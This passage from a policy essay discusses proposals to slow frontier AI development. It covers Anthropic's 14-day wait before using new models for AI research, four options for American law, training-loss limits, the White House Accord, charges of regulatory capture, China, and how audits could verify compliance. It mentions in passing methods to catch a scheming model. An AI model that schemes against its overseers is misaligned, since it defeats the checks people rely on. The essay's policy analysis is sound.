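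Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to the pressure on a company that has to balance safety with investors who want new models. The race models would similarly predict that a company will accept a bigger sacrifice if everyone makes it. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

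Congress could take up the idea after January, when Democrats control both houses. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, but the White House may be unreceptive (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Four options for American law

The AI Futures Project published domestic proposals in August, a week after the employees' letter. Lifland and colleagues think the American government could already require its companies to slow down with essentially no preparation, though preparing would make the slowdown work better and cost less. They describe four options and would introduce them mostly in order of difficulty.

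The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models a lab uses only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring labs to use all their compute to serve customers. The next option would be either to require minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, perhaps 70 and 25 percent, or to limit which models a lab may use for AI research. The government would measure what models can do to determine whether the shares needed changing. The hardest option is a ceiling on risk, with outside assessors estimating how dangerous each company's work is.

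Only the minimum shares directly set how much safety work receives. They are also relatively easy to check, because an auditor can count chips. The ceiling on risk is more attractive in principle, since a lab would be allowed to go faster if it became safer, but it requires agreement on numbers that experts estimate very differently. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month, which would let a lab impose a risk of more than 11 percent over a year. They acknowledge that a system based on such subjective judgements of risk would be vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

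Their best guess for the limit on research models is that a lab should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The next table compares this wait with the others, assuming that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Wait | Who suggests it | Horizon of the newest model, compared with the one doing research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | 1.1 times as long |
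| 60 to 90 days | Amodei, for American labs | 1.5 to 1.8 times as long |
| 9 months | Lifland and colleagues, for American labs | 5.7 times as long |

In practice, AI improves in jumps as new models arrive, so the time between models matters too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks apart. At that rate, a 14-day wait would leave a new model most of the interval to help build its successor. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave it little or no time to do so, and it would mostly help build the model after that.

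### A limit on training loss

The limit on pretraining loss that Pachocki and Kaplan have discussed can be applied without counting chips or days. The loss measures how much probability the model gives to the text that actually comes next. If the loss is L, in natural logarithms, the typical probability is e^(−L), so a fall in loss from 1.8 to 1.7 would raise that probability from 16.5 to 18.3 percent.

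A limit of this kind is harder to escape with clever engineering than a cap on compute, because a lab that trains more efficiently reaches the limit with fewer chips. But labs cut text into pieces in different ways and train on different material, so they would need to test their models on the same text, in the same units, and keep that text out of their training data. An outsider would need access to unreleased models to check.

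The scheme would bind only the labs that promised to follow it. It also has no rule about what a lab does with its chips once it reaches the limit. The lab could give them to safety researchers or customers, or use them for reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. This set of voluntary commitments is the agreement with the most signatories and is among the loosest. Amodei says it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

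The auditors are therefore due to be in place a month before the standards. That order makes sense if they spend January learning how each company works, but they will have no common standard to apply until February. Also, because internal controls are procedures, a company could have excellent ones while spending 95 percent of its research compute on capabilities, and the published terms set no size for the safety teams. So the Accord may improve companies' safety work without changing how much of it they do.

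The voluntary accord's advantage is that it includes all the main American competitors. Google, Meta and SpaceX have published much less about their safety spending than Anthropic has, and an auditor inside each company would at least let someone outside management see it. If the standards later required companies to report how they divide their compute, they would have a common measure for a future agreement. But a voluntary accord is weak protection against a company changing its mind, as Anthropic did about its promise to pause.

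### Is this regulatory capture?

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry, or its strongest company, shapes regulation for its own benefit. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for the proposals.

The suspicion has a basis. Karpf points out that the man asking everyone to slow down runs the company that is winning. Anthropic proposed a pause in June, days after confidentially filing for its public offering, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics saw the proposal as a business strategy. Curi and colleagues quote a post on X by Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who wrote that technology companies in general have long said one thing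 while their lobbyists did the opposite.

The effect on competitors depends on the kind of rule. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. If a law makes both work at half speed, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present position, so the lead doubles in calendar time. If a law sets an absolute limit, such as a minimum training loss, the leader reaches it and stops, and the follower catches up. An incumbent that wanted to protect its lead would therefore prefer a speed limit. Amodei has proposed a speed limit, but his waiting period takes the best research assistant away from the company that has it, currently Anthropic. Kaplan has also offered to work on measures that could support an absolute limit.

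Assessments and audits, however, cost a small company a larger share of its income than a large one. Lawfare reports that some bills apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them. A high threshold is still the obvious remedy, because the race to AGI involves a handful of companies with revenues far above that.

Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may support common rules because these relieve them of the pressure to cut corners to keep up, which can be good for them and for everyone else. This explanation doesn't assume that companies are either cynical or selfless. I think it explains why executives who warn about AI keep building it, but it gives no reason to let them write the rules.

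Sacks's preferences may be close to those of the people he criticises. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes him as sceptical of self-improving AI and in favour of spending more compute on great products instead. Mark Zuckerberg has also suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving users. The AI Futures Project wants to require roughly the same shift by law, for very different reasons. A rule that moved compute from frontier research to customers could therefore win support from people who would never vote for a bill presented as a safety measure.

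### Rivals abroad

A law that bound every American lab would still not bind Chinese labs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". On China, this section considers only whether slowing American labs by law would give China the lead, and leaves aside the general case for and against racing.

Lifland and colleagues reply that an American delay would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models and algorithms to copy or steal. But once Chinese labs caught up, further delay would no longer slow them.

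Amodei would keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China, and he has welcomed an incident hotline between the US and Chinese governments. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Leicht expects that Congress and the White House may soon be willing to restrain American AI, whether or not there is a deal with China.

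Agreements between governments face a harder problem. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because a lead of a few months could be permanent and a country could easily break out of the agreement. This objection is stronger against an agreement to stop at the last moment, when one hidden push could decide the race, than against modest limits adopted while a country that cheated would still need a year to win, because the other side would then have time to notice and respond.

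### Can anyone check?

A limit changes the race only if each company believes the others are keeping to it. Leicht says limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they are fairly easy to game. Lifland and colleagues' proposal would need auditors to tell when staff are using an AI for AI research, which is not obvious when the same model writes code for both products and training runs.

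Random checks can help catch labs that cheat. Dean and Larsen's plan has labs describe about 30 randomly chosen projects in each fortnightly report. If a lab mislabelled one project in a hundred, and auditors recognised every false label, they would have a 26 percent chance of catching it from a single report and a 95 percent chance after ten. But ten reports take twenty weeks, and METR's time horizon more than doubles in that time. So repeated sampling is a poor deterrent against a short sprint, though it works well against quiet cheating that goes on for years.

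Embedded evaluators can ask questions as the work happens, and staff can tell them things that aren't in the logs. But they depend on the company's goodwill, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its report. A legal right of entry would reduce that dependence more than better measurements would.

The race models also differ on whether checking helps. Armstrong and colleagues found that firms take more risks when they know each other's positions, while hidden capabilities make pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's game. These findings are compatible because firms in the Armstrong model choose once and never respond, so they can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. Over repeated rounds, a firm that can see its rival stop has a reason to stop too. Auditors might therefore do best to publish whether each company is keeping its limits while revealing as little as possible about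 how close it is to the next breakthrough.

### What one company can do alone

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that progress in safety methods, the ability to evaluate risk, and restraint in building capabilities all make advanced AI safer to develop. A company can work on the first two on its own, and its rivals can use the results. Publishing a better way to catch a scheming model gives rivals little competitive advantage and also protects people from other companies' models. Rivals do limit how much a company can restrain its capabilities work, but it still has some room to do so.

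Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in training, and Amodei wrote in a November essay that it would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company is not satisfied by then. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is also holding new frontier models back from the public until it has better classifiers for misuse. It had already reassigned dozens of technical employees from capability research to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

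These are real changes in priorities, and much of the staff comes from capability research rather than products. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. If so, it differs from OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures or warnings. If METR's trend holds, a rival that kept working through the six weeks would increase the length of task its models can do by about 30 percent. Anthropic can accept that because it is ahead. A company already six weeks behind would give up much more of its chance of leading, and in the Armstrong model it also has less to lose by taking risks.

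The announcement did not drive down Anthropic's share price. The shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day the essay appeared, after falling below their offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading shows little about how shareholders would react to a six-month delay, but the fear that a listed company can't announce any delay looks exaggerated.

Amodei has long hoped that good practice would spread through a "race to the top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it is plausible that rivals would copy practices that help a lab hire scarce researchers. They seem less likely to copy a long delay, because they could instead hire the researchers who don't want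 to wait.

Amodei thinks setting an example works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's approach encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei partly concedes the second point. A lab that accepted it could deliberately let its lead shrink and spend the time on safety without losing much influence.

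A step that a company takes alone will also have more effect if rivals can verify it and know what would end it. Anthropic could, for example, let its embedded evaluators confirm the 14-day wait, and promise in advance to extend it to 30 days if another leading lab adopts the same rule under the same checks. Anthropic would lose little if no lab followed, and if one did, each company would get a verified delay from the other in return for its own, which an open letter can't provide.
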